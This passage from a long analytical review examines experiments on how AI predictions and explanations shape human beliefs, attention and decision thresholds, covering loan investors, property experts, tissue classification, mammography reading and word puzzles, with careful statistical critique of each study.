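|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With AI | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The AI's predictions were right about 69 per cent of the time, so both groups would have done better by following them. People who saw explanations followed the predictions less often, although they thought the AI was right 71 per cent of the time, close to the other group's estimate of 72 per cent.

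Most of the harm during the aided stage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5 per cent of the time and decided correctly in 53.5 per cent of cases. People with opaque predictions overruled it 21.2 per cent of the time and decided correctly in 78.9 per cent of cases. The two percentages add up to about 100 in both groups, which is possible only if practically all of these predictions were correct.

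Even an accurate explanation could have this effect. Suppose the model starts from a 60 per cent chance of repayment. A borrower's competitiveness lowers it by 13 points, her patience and her gender raise it by 7 points each, and her other traits cancel out. The result is 61 per cent, so the model predicts repayment. The investor sees a long red bar for competitiveness, which confirms what he already suspected, and decides that the estimate is too high. If he takes off another 13 points, he gets 48 per cent and does not lend. But the model had already subtracted those points, so he has counted the same fact twice. He could not have noticed this from the display, because the bars had no numbers. A loan officer makes the same mistake if she refuses an applicant because the bar for debt is long, even though the applicant's total risk is acceptable.

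The suspicion also grew stronger. At the start, participants invested with 56 per cent of the most competitive borrowers and 70 per cent of the others, a gap of about 13 points. In the final stage, the gap was still 13 points among people who had seen opaque predictions, but almost 24 among those who had seen explanations. In fact, the most competitive borrowers repaid in 77.4 per cent of cases and the others in 79.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence in either experiment that explanations strengthened a mistaken belief, although the pool had only 50 borrowers and the belief might be more accurate for people in general.

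About 79 per cent of borrowers repaid, so someone who invested every time would have been right more often than the AI or either group. With AI support, people who saw explanations were more cautious than those who did not, but only with borrowers who would have repaid. They invested in 57.5 per cent of these borrowers, compared with 64.6 per cent for people without explanations. The published figures imply that both groups turned away 57 or 58 per cent of the borrowers who would have kept the money.

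### Property experts state their beliefs in euros

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. The researchers, with help from a German estate agents' association, recruited 153 people who had worked in the property industry for almost 14 years on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments that differed in only three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had a low, average or high share of Green voters.

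For each of four apartments, experts set sliders between −2,500 and +2,500 euros to show how much each factor raised or lowered the price from the average of 9,600 euros. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Next they estimated the prices of eight other apartments, either alone, with an opaque AI prediction, or with a prediction and its SHAP values in euros. Then they set the sliders for the first four apartments again. The researchers paid experts for accuracy, so they had a reason to report what they believed about prices rather than just repeat what the system had shown.

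Experts who saw explanations moved their sliders by 299 euros on average, compared with 165 euros for those who saw opaque predictions and 166 euros for those who had no AI support. Because the researchers assigned experts to these conditions at random, this is strong evidence that explanations changed what experts believed, or at least what they were willing to bet on. In a regression based on the weighted-average model of belief, explanations reduced the weight of the prior belief by 0.24 and raised the weight of the SHAP value by 0.25.

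To look for confirmation bias, the researchers took the experts who had seen explanations and fitted a second regression, which in simplified form is

later belief = *b*₁ × prior + *b*₂ × score + *b*₃ × confirm + *b*₄ × (score × confirm) + controls

The score is the average SHAP value that the expert saw for the factor. "Confirm" is 1 if the prior and the score have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The weight of the score is therefore *b*₂ when it conflicts with the prior and *b*₂ + *b*₄ when it confirms it. The researchers estimated *b*₂ at 0.303 and *b*₄ at 0.166. Compared with a score of zero, a score of +600 euros would raise an expert's later belief by 0.303 × 600 = 182 euros if she had thought the factor lowered prices, and by 0.469 × 600 = 281 euros if she had thought it raised them. The table repeats the calculation for beliefs held with lower confidence (below 4 on the scale) and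 higher confidence (4 or 5). It leaves out *b*₃, which was not statistically significant in any of the three regressions.

| Prior beliefs | Effect of +600 when it conflicts | Effect of +600 when it confirms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 182 euros | 281 euros |
| Less confident | 206 euros | 271 euros |
| More confident | 87 euros | 268 euros |

Experts' confidence made almost no difference to how they used a score that agreed with them. When the score disagreed, it had less than half as much effect on confidently held beliefs as on less confident ones. This pattern looks like bias, because an ideal reasoner with good grounds for confidence should move less in response to new evidence whichever side it supports.

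Even so, confident experts moved towards conflicting scores on average, and there is no sign that contradiction pushed them further away. The coefficients reported by Bauer and colleagues suggest that explanations narrow existing differences between colleagues in this task, although the paper warns that they may widen them. For example, two experts with priors of +400 and −400 begin 800 euros apart. If both see a score of +600, they would end about 505 apart, compared with about 625 without explanations. The asymmetry slows their convergence, because they would end about 395 apart if they gave conflicting and confirming scores equal weight.

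The experiment also does not show which of these beliefs were mistaken. The AI system accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in prices outside its training data, but nobody knows how much Green voters truly contribute to the price of an apartment in Cologne. The euro figures measure how far experts moved towards the model, whether or not that brought them closer to the truth.

### How secure is the asymmetry?

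The scores had the same sign as experts' priors in 49.6 per cent of cases, about what chance would produce and surprisingly low for professionals judging familiar factors. Some may have misunderstood the task of comparing each apartment with the average one. Others may have left a slider at its starting position of zero. Zero has no sign, so the definition would not count any score as confirming it, although an expert with no opinion has no belief to defend.

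A larger problem is that priors with the same sign as the score also tend to be closer to it. Every negative prior is more than 600 euros from a score of +600, while a positive prior is that far away only if it is above +1,200. People may discount claims that are far from their own estimate, whether or not the signs match. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing experts whose priors are equally far from the score, such as −100 and +1,300, which are both 700 euros away.

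The main result held when the researchers used a stricter definition, under which a score counts as confirming only if the prior is closer to the score than to either zero or the nearer end of the slider. For a score of +600, the prior must be between about +300 and +1,550. But this definition itself depends on distance, so the check cannot show that distance is irrelevant.

The regression could show some asymmetry even if explanations had no effect. Suppose an expert remembers that a balcony raises the price but not the figure she gave. Her second answer will again be positive, perhaps near some typical value, whether her first was +200 or +1,200. A straight-line adjustment for her prior misses this, because the sign of her first answer predicts the second better than its size does. The variable for confirming scores also depends on the sign of the prior, so it picks up some of what the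 adjustment missed. Researchers can check for this by running the same regression on experts who never saw the scores. Bauer and colleagues had two such groups but report the confirmation analysis only for experts who saw explanations.

That analysis used 708 stated beliefs, which at 12 per person means only 59 experts. Each expert judged the same three factors in four apartments, so her 12 answers are likely to resemble one another. The researchers allowed for differences in experts' average answers, but they do not mention adjusting the standard errors for repeated answers by the same person. If those answers were correlated, the estimates are less precise than they appear. The researchers also list no adjustment for which factor a belief was about. If most conflicts concerned one factor that experts already knew well from other sources, that alone could explain why their beliefs changed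 less.

The researchers did not formally test whether the asymmetry was greater among confident beliefs. They found a significant asymmetry in one subset and not in the other, which does not establish that the two differ. The estimates of *b*₄ were 0.301 for confident beliefs and 0.107 for less confident ones, with standard errors of 0.094 and 0.077. A rough comparison gives

*z* = (0.301 − 0.107) / √(0.094² + 0.077²) ≈ 1.6

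A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine if the two groups were the same. The difference is clearer for responses to conflicting scores alone, with a *z* of about 2.3, but confident people with good knowledge should respond less to conflict anyway.

Reasonable distrust of a surprising source could also produce the asymmetry, and the experts had no way to check the system's record as they worked. In the working paper, Bauer and colleagues divided the lay investors in the first experiment into those who guessed that the AI was right at least 75 per cent of the time and those who guessed less. Investors with less trust hardly changed their weights in the final stage, except for openness. Those with more trust did, which suggests that people learn from explanations mainly when they believe the system is accurate. But even they did not give agreeableness less weight,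 so distrust of the whole system is unlikely to fully account for the asymmetry. The comparison is weakened by the fact that investors made their guesses after they had started using the system, so some may have trusted it because its explanations agreed with them.

The evidence that explanations moved experts' beliefs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that confirmation bias determined how far they moved.

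### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

At the end of the second experiment, each expert priced one more apartment without help. It was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The AI system had never used data from Chemnitz, and the researchers found that prices there depended on other factors. In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters had added about 652 euros to the price, and a low share had subtracted about 613.

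| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Low Green vote | High Green vote |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,752 euros | 5,231 euros |
| Opaque predictions | 5,141 euros | 4,600 euros |
| Predictions with explanations | 3,140 euros | 6,092 euros |

Experts who had seen the explanations gave much lower prices in districts with few Green voters and higher prices in districts with many. The effect came mainly from experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most during the experiment. Bauer and colleagues count this as a spillover, though a second housing market is much closer to the original task than the daughter's boyfriend is in their loan example.

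The size of the effect is uncertain. The explanations implied a difference of about 1,265 euros between the two kinds of district, but the experts who had seen them put the difference at 2,952 euros, even though they were pricing apartments in a cheaper city. They may have exaggerated what they had learned. However, each expert priced only one apartment, so every average in the table comes from a small number of people. Experts who had seen opaque predictions gave higher prices where the Green vote was low, for no obvious reason, which suggests that chance alone can shift these averages by several hundred euros. The result for districts with a high Green vote was only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1).

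Explanations from one market changed experts' price estimates in another by about a fifth, but this spillover did not make the experts measurably less accurate. Their estimates were about as far from actual prices as those of the other groups.

### Keeping a bias without an explanation

In both experiments, people who saw predictions without explanations showed no significant lasting change. Bauer and colleagues conclude that explanations are what allow an AI system to reshape people's understanding. But *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports a lasting effect without explanations.

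Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed a fictitious disease. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. Everyone practised until they could apply their rule. Some then worked with a simulated AI system that labelled each sample "positive" or "negative" without giving reasons. The labels were correct except for one type of sample. Under the first version of the rule, these were samples with 40 per cent dark cells, which the system always labelled positive.

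In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people using the AI misclassified 35 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group still got 18 per cent wrong and the second 5 per cent. In the third experiment, people who began with the AI misclassified 37 per cent of these samples, and still misclassified 33 per cent without it. Others worked alone first, which Vicente and Matute had hoped would protect them. When they then used the AI, their error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent. About 81 per cent of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

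The researchers suggest that people may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again, or that they may have learned a new way of classifying samples from the AI. The pattern of errors favours the second interpretation. If people had not been paying attention, they should also have made mistakes on samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which were just as close to the boundary. Participants got no more than 2 per cent of those wrong after the AI was gone. They also carried the bias over to evenly mixed samples, which they had never seen with the AI. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 out of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among those who had not yet used it.

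It is less clear that the participants' beliefs changed, because Vicente and Matute did not ask them to state the rule again. They may have remembered the rule and needed less evidence to call a doubtful sample positive. But Bauer and colleagues also inferred beliefs from decisions in their first experiment. If decisions count as evidence of beliefs, both studies show lasting learning.

The tasks differ in how easily people can work out the system's logic from its answers. The tissue samples varied in one visible respect, and the system repeated the same error ten times, so people learned the bias from its labels without any explanation. The investors needed an explanation to learn that competitiveness mattered most, because nobody could have worked that out from ten traits and 20 yes-or-no predictions.

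The apartment task falls between these two. With only three factors and eight predicted prices, a careful expert could have estimated some of the contributions by comparing prices, and some experts may have done so. The weight of the SHAP values was 0.083 higher among experts who saw only the predictions than among those who had no AI, compared with an increase of 0.249 for explanations. For a score of +600, these increases amount to about 50 and 149 euros. The smaller increase was not statistically significant, but with a standard error of 0.050, the estimate does not rule out a modest effect. People can probably learn a system's logic without explanations, but much less easily.

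Vicente and Matute's participants also abandoned a correct rule, although they had learned it only minutes before and had no reason to care about it. Opaque advice can therefore damage correct beliefs, and a bank's loan officers may still absorb the system's biases even if the bank hides the factor scores from them. Neither study shows whether explanations would have reduced or worsened the tissue bias. Participants might have spotted the error sooner, or accepted it more readily because it came with a reason.

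### Explanations and confidence in one's own judgement

No independent team seems to have published a replication of either experiment by Bauer and colleagues. All three researchers also co-wrote the closest successor, *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), which instead investigated whether explanations help people recognise the limits of their own ability (metacognition).

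In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices. In another, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system, whose answer they would see only at the end. They also stated how confident they were in their own ability. Before starting, some saw plots of how the system used each factor across all cases, along with three worked examples. The others received no explanation.

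People who had seen the plots judged their own ability more accurately. They delegated more often and made better choices about which cases to delegate. They benefited mainly when the plots showed that the system's logic differed from their own, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves.

This can be consistent with the earlier finding that people resist explanations that conflict with their beliefs, because von Zahn and colleagues measured people's confidence in performing the task, whereas the slider experiment measured beliefs about individual factors. Von Zahn and colleagues also report that participants did not change how they solved the task. A loan officer could see that the system relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new customer, conclude that her own judgement of new customers may be poor, and pass those cases to the system. Her decisions would improve, but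 she might still hold the same mistaken belief about why new customers default, and it could mislead her again when the system was unavailable.

The form of the explanation might also matter. Bauer and colleagues suggested that an overview of a system's logic could reduce confirmation bias, because people cannot pick out only the cases that suit them. The later experiments used such overviews, and people did respond when these conflicted with their beliefs. However, the experiments compared an overview with no explanation, so they cannot show whether it works better than scores for each case. People also saw the overview before committing to any answers, which may have made it easier to accept.

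Lower confidence is useful only when people are overconfident. The estate agents and finance professionals were, so doubt brought their confidence closer to their actual performance. But an officer who is right about self-employed borrowers may also begin to doubt herself when she sees a system treat them differently than she does. She would then delegate the cases she judges better than the system does.

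## Experiments on attention and the amount of evidence people require

An explanation can change how people weigh evidence only if they look at it. We can't tell from the decisions of the lay investors who went back to relying on agreeableness whether they rejected or never noticed the short bar beside it. Some researchers have therefore measured how long people spend on explanations and where they look, and others have estimated how much evidence people require before they say yes.

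### Skimming reasons that agree

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, planned to compare ways of presenting explanations but found that participants often hardly looked at them. The analysis covers 283 paid online participants, who saw data on 15 university students, such as their grades and tuition debt, and predicted whether each one would graduate or drop out. They made a first prediction alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the factors behind it, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text. The AI was right in about 73 per cent of cases, and participants never learned which of their predictions were correct.

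As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, against the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent failed this one. Other results suggest that participants were taking the task seriously, though the researchers first suspected they were not. People who decided within two seconds were as accurate as those who took longer, and seeing the AI's suggestions raised accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. The instruction was in the easiest case of the set, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so nobody needed the explanation. Some people may have read the instruction and declined to give an answer they knew was wrong.

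Across all cases, people took 54 per cent as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. These times include deciding as well as reading, and people the AI disagrees with have to consider whether to switch even when there is no explanation to read. Spillner and colleagues found a similar proportional gap among people who saw no explanation.

In seconds, however, the gap between agreement and disagreement was larger when there was more to read. Text explanations made the final choice take about four times as long. If someone without an explanation takes 4 seconds after a disagreement and 2.2 after an agreement, someone with a text explanation would take about 16 and 8.7. The gap grows from about two seconds to about seven, probably in part because people read less of the text after an agreement.

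This can entrench mistaken beliefs because the AI's prediction can match a person's answer while its explanation contradicts her reasons. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because she distrusts the self-employed, and then see that the system also predicts default. If she moves on at once, she will count this as support for her view and miss scores that might contradict it, such as +12 for debt and −3 for self-employment. The analysis of reading times did not separate agreement with correct first choices from agreement with mistaken ones, but a person who doesn't know that she is wrong has no reason to read more carefully.

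When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 42.9 per cent of cases. Compared with no explanation, bar charts multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and text explanations by 6.5. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7). If 30 per cent of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise that to about 74 per cent.

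The forms of explanation that people spent longest on were also the most persuasive, but they did not help everyone tell good advice from bad. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI's advice in 76.7 per cent of cases when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong.

People were also less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice. They may have become attached to it, since longer first decisions were no more accurate than quick ones. But people probably spent longer on harder cases, so taking more time could still have given them better grounds for their choice than guessing quickly.

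### Reading the longest bars

People who read an explanation may use only part of it. In the think-aloud study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, students shown signed scores often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the total seemed close to zero. One student estimated the total by judging which colour had more influence overall.

Looking at the largest bar is quick and often works, but it fails when many small factors outweigh a large one. If debt adds 6 points to an applicant's predicted risk and five other factors each subtract 2, the predicted risk is 4 points below average. An officer who looks only at the debt bar will think it is above average.

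The researchers then tested 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed questions about the display. Participants practised predicting an AI's output while seeing signed scores, unsigned importance scores or no explanation, and then took tests with and without the display. Those who had practised with explanations generally did better even without them, so they had retained some knowledge of the model.

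To infer how each person reasoned, the researchers wrote a computer model of each strategy and checked which one best fitted the person's 18 answers in a test. One strategy compares a new case with remembered cases, using only the few attributes that had the highest importance scores:

distance = (1/*k*) × sum of (new value − remembered value)² over the *k* highest-scoring attributes

The closer a remembered case is to the current one, the more it influences the answer. In this model, people store only the attributes of a case that they attend to, so the others cannot affect later judgements that draw on that case, even after the display has gone. An explanation that directs attention would therefore also determine what people remember.

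This strategy fitted best in 18 to 37 per cent of tests with importance scores, depending on the dataset. In another 22 to 35 per cent, people seemed to ignore the scores and rely on the same few attributes every time. Signed scores produced more consistent reasoning while they were visible. Once they disappeared, only 32 to 65 per cent of tests still fitted the strategy of adding up the factors.

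These percentages are rough, because 18 yes-or-no answers are not much evidence of how someone thinks, and random guessing was the best fit for about 14 per cent of participants. The researchers did not record eye movements, so they had to infer what people attended to. Each case had only five attributes, whereas a loan file may contain dozens, so a loan officer could overlook much more.

### Marked and unmarked evidence

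The clearest evidence that people overlook what a system does not point out comes from medical imaging. Since the late 1990s, hospitals have used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on images such as mammograms. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) studied its effects in an artificial search task. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in images made to resemble mammograms. When the software failed to mark a T, students were more likely to miss it. This effect was greater when 10 per cent of images contained a T than when half did.

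A careful person could show the same pattern. Suppose software marks 80 per cent of targets and never marks anything else. If half of the images contain a target, an unmarked image still has a 17 per cent chance of containing one. If only a tenth do, the chance is about 2 per cent, and there is much less reason to keep looking. People are then least likely to find the targets that the software misses. In a second experiment, the software gave its finding only after a student had selected part of the image, and students were no longer more likely to miss the targets that it had missed.

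Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found similar harms when people searched mammograms for cancers. Correct marks reduced missed cancers, but incorrect marks increased both missed cancers and false alarms.

AI errors can also mislead professionals who read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed the cancer. The readers' eyes also paused on these images less often and for less time. Taib, Partridge and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation bias in action*. Their ten readers came from the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

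Looking at less of an image is not always harmful. In a mammography study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the lesions, and made more accurate diagnoses (summarised in Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*). If the AI's marks are usually right, people may benefit from spending less time on the rest of the image and more on the marked areas.

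In their own experiment, Matsumoto and colleagues found that radiologists searched more widely when boxes marked suspected lesions. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with the boxes, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. When a box was correct, they looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs with it than without it. But they always read the images with boxes first, so they may have been more thorough because they had not seen the images before.

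The results for unmarked lesions varied greatly among the three radiologists. One, who went along with the display in 95 per cent of cases, found only two of 12 lesions on images that had no box, but found eight of the same 12 in the later session. The other two found slightly more of these lesions in the first session than in the second. Three people and 12 images provide weak evidence about radiologists in general, but an average would have hidden how many more lesions the first radiologist missed in the first session.

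The imaging studies show that marking one place on an image can lead people to miss things elsewhere, but they do not show that a list of reasons has the same effect on a loan officer, who can still read the unlisted facts in the applicant's file. A location mark gives no reason for the suspicion, so it is not a full explanation. It also works as a recommendation, since a box suggests a lesion and an image without boxes suggests that there is none.

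There is less evidence on how written explanations affect attention. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, had nurses and shift planners wear eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Participants generally liked the short explanations that came with the suggestions, but the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. These two results don't show whether people examined the plan less closely when they had explanations to read.

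### Sensitivity and criterion

People can miss an unmarked lesion because they do not see it well enough, or because they see something but decide it is too weak to report. Drew and colleagues suggested the second possibility, that people may require more evidence to report anything the software has not marked. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

The theory assumes that each case gives a person an impression of a certain strength. A loan officer looking for future defaulters gets a stronger impression, on average, from people who will default than from people who will repay, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well she can tell the groups apart, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (In medicine the same word means the share of diseased people whom a test detects.) The criterion, *c*, is her evidence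 threshold, the strength at which she starts to predict default. It is zero when her threshold is halfway between the two averages, and positive when she requires more evidence.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of defaulters she flags, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of good borrowers she flags:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The function *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *Z*(0.5) is 0, *Z*(0.84) is about 1 and *Z*(0.16) is about −1. The table shows an officer who judges 100 future defaulters and 100 good borrowers, first alone and then with a system.

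| | Alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters she flags | 69 | 84 |
| Good borrowers she flags | 16 | 31 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 153 | 153 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.25 | −0.25 |

She now requires less evidence before she flags someone, so she catches 15 more defaulters but also wrongly flags 15 more good borrowers. She still makes 153 correct decisions and is no better at telling defaulters from good borrowers.

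Information about a system can change how much evidence people require, even if it gives no reasons for the system's output. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people without medical training. Most of them searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer, with software that correctly marked 33, 67 or 83 per cent of the cancers. People who knew this figure were worse at telling mammograms with a cancer from those without (lower sensitivity) and needed less evidence to report one (a lower criterion) than people who did not.

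The accuracy figure was easy to misunderstand. In the 67 per cent condition, the software correctly marked eight of the 12 cancers but also drew 49 boxes in the wrong place, so only 14 per cent of its boxes contained a cancer. Someone who took 67 per cent as the chance that a box was right would say yes far too readily. However, knowing the figure did not increase false alarms in the 83 per cent condition, where this mistake should have been just as tempting. People who knew the accuracy used a criterion that did not differ significantly from that of people who had no software, whereas people who did not know it were stricter in the two less accurate conditions. Knowing the accuracy therefore seems to have moved people back towards the criterion they would use without software.

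### A lower threshold with the same accuracy

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory to test whether AI recommendations and explanations lower the amount of evidence people require. In each word puzzle, the 290 participants saw 16 words, decided whether a particular theme was present and, if they thought it was, identified the words that supported it. Some puzzles contained words that suggested a false theme. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 produced the AI support in advance, and the researchers calibrated it to be right 70 per cent of the time.

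Participants worked under one of five designs. The table shows how far the threshold differed from that of people working alone.

| Design | Change in *c* |
|---|---|
| No AI | (comparison group) |
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and uncertainty cues | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven support, which helps people weigh the evidence without recommending an answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

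Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. People took longer with hypothesis-driven support (48.5 seconds per puzzle) than with a plain recommendation (28.9 seconds). The threshold fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten among people who had a plain recommendation or one with an explanation, but not among those who worked alone or had hypothesis-driven support.

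The explanation group had the largest fall, but its display also included cues about uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra fall came from the reasons. The task may also have contributed, because people who said yes had to identify the supporting words, and an explanation that pointed to such words would have made yes an easier answer.

Benk and Miller describe the lower threshold as a hidden bias, but they also report that the starting threshold was strict, at 1.16. If we assume a sensitivity of 1, someone with that threshold would recognise about 25 of 100 real themes and accept about 5 of 100 false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to about 37 and 9, which means more correct answers if real and false themes are equally common. Whether the change is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. In the paper's example of a forensic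 analyst, it would be worrying because a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person.

A lower measured threshold also does not prove that people's own standards have changed. An AI that recognises 70 per cent of real themes and accepts 30 per cent of false ones accepts themes much more often than the person described above. If she copied it in one puzzle out of ten and otherwise judged exactly as before, her measured threshold would fall by 0.17. If she copied it in one puzzle out of five, her threshold would fall by 0.31. These figures are close to the ones in the experiment, so following the advice could explain most of the effect.

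Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at puzzles where the AI said no. A person whose standards had dropped would say yes more often on these puzzles than people working alone, while a person who sometimes copied the AI would say yes less often. Researchers could also remove the AI and see whether people's standards stayed lower.

The result for hypothesis-driven support is less clear than the contrast with the other designs suggests. Its estimated effect was −0.09 (standard error 0.06), so the true effect could plausibly lie between −0.21 and +0.03, a range that includes the effect of a plain recommendation. There is much stronger evidence that hypothesis-driven support lowers the threshold less than a recommendation with an explanation does.

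The paper also claims that experts are as susceptible as novices, but its participants were members of the public. Those with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity but did not have a different threshold. That finding is about where people set their threshold, while the claim is about how far a recommendation moves it. To support the claim, researchers would have to show that the designs moved the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people equally, then repeat the test with professionals who make such decisions.

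## Experiments that vary what the explanation says

In the word puzzles, people's thresholds may have fallen because of the reasons they read, or because the screen showed more material in favour of "yes". Researchers can test whether the content matters by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the reasons. Some have replaced true reasons with false ones, while others have changed whether people see a loan applicant's gender or added a warning that the system may be biased.

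### False reasons for correct advice

People can learn from false reasons even when the advice that comes with them is always right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified twelve more in one of four groups of 40: without AI, with the AI's answer, with the answer and a correct explanation, or with the answer and an incorrect explanation. Finally, they all classified another six alone.

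The AI's answers were always correct, but some of the explanations were not. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers checked them. The incorrect explanations described features of a different architectural style, chosen so that nobody could rule them out just by looking at the photograph. For example, one might correctly call a building Art Deco but point to its symmetrical front and evenly spaced windows, which are typical of Georgian houses.

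False reasons lowered people's accuracy while they had the AI's help, even though the AI identified every building's style correctly. They also lowered accuracy afterwards, when people worked alone. Participants who had read false reasons were also worse at describing the three styles in their own words. A language model marked these descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two human raters.

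The participants' descriptions are the best evidence that their mental models had changed, because they could not have produced them by copying the AI. The false reasons did damage even though participants had read accurate descriptions at the start and could reopen them while working with the AI. But the participants were beginners who had learned the material only minutes earlier, and the final test had only six buildings. The experiment does not show whether the damage lasts or whether it would affect architects.

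A loan officer whose system has predicted defaults well for years could understandably make the same mistake and assume that its explanations are equally good. A record of correct predictions is weak evidence about the quality of the explanations, because different software may produce them.

Expertise seems to offer some protection against incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues (2024) had people identify birds with an AI's help and varied whether its explanations were correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. Someone who knows what a species looks like can notice that an explanation describes a different bird.

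However, misleading explanations can influence people even when they are able to check them. Cabitza and Natali (2024) gave people logic puzzles, which can be checked without special knowledge, along with accurate advice and misleading explanations. The explanations still influenced them, an effect the researchers call an "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI).

False explanations can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had been winners or losers. Some saw explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. They followed the AI less often than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. The two experiments may have had different results because most people have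 opinions about pop songs but not about Georgian windows. If so, a bad explanation will mislead a new loan officer about a factor she has never considered, while an experienced officer will more often dismiss it.

An AI giving a convincing explanation for wrong advice is a different case from all of these. In the clinical experiment *Fool Me Once?* (2024), for instance, relatively high-quality written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong.

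### How faithful the reasons need to be

The false explanations of buildings and birds were entirely wrong, but SHAP and LIME scores are more likely to be partly wrong. Baer and colleagues tested how much partial errors matter. Their 200 participants learned to predict whether a simulated AI would put each line graph in class A or class B. The researchers had built the AI, so they knew exactly which stretch of the line determined its answer. A coloured highlight overlapped with that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

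People predicted the AI less accurately with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with 100 per cent, but they did no worse with 55 per cent than with 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. More faithful explanations can therefore improve people's understanding of a model, but an improvement that developers can measure may make no difference to users.

Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Less faithful highlights reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Suppose 40 of 100 people work out the rule and score 95 per cent, while the rest guess and score 50. The average is 68. If only 20 work it out, the average falls to 59, although nobody scores near 59.

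People's own ratings of how well they had done were related to their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights. Some people predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used. A loan officer could therefore predict her system's decisions and still be mistaken about which factors it relies on.

The experiment measured people's knowledge of the AI, using graphs that had no real-world meaning. When a model is wrong about the world, a more faithful explanation could do more harm, because people will learn the model's error more accurately.

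### Highlights that follow whatever stands out

Explanations can mislead without anyone intending it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, showed how this happens with image attributions, the coloured maps that mark which parts of a picture supposedly mattered to a model. They trained models to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of all the pictures had a watermark, so it gave no information. A third version had no watermarks.

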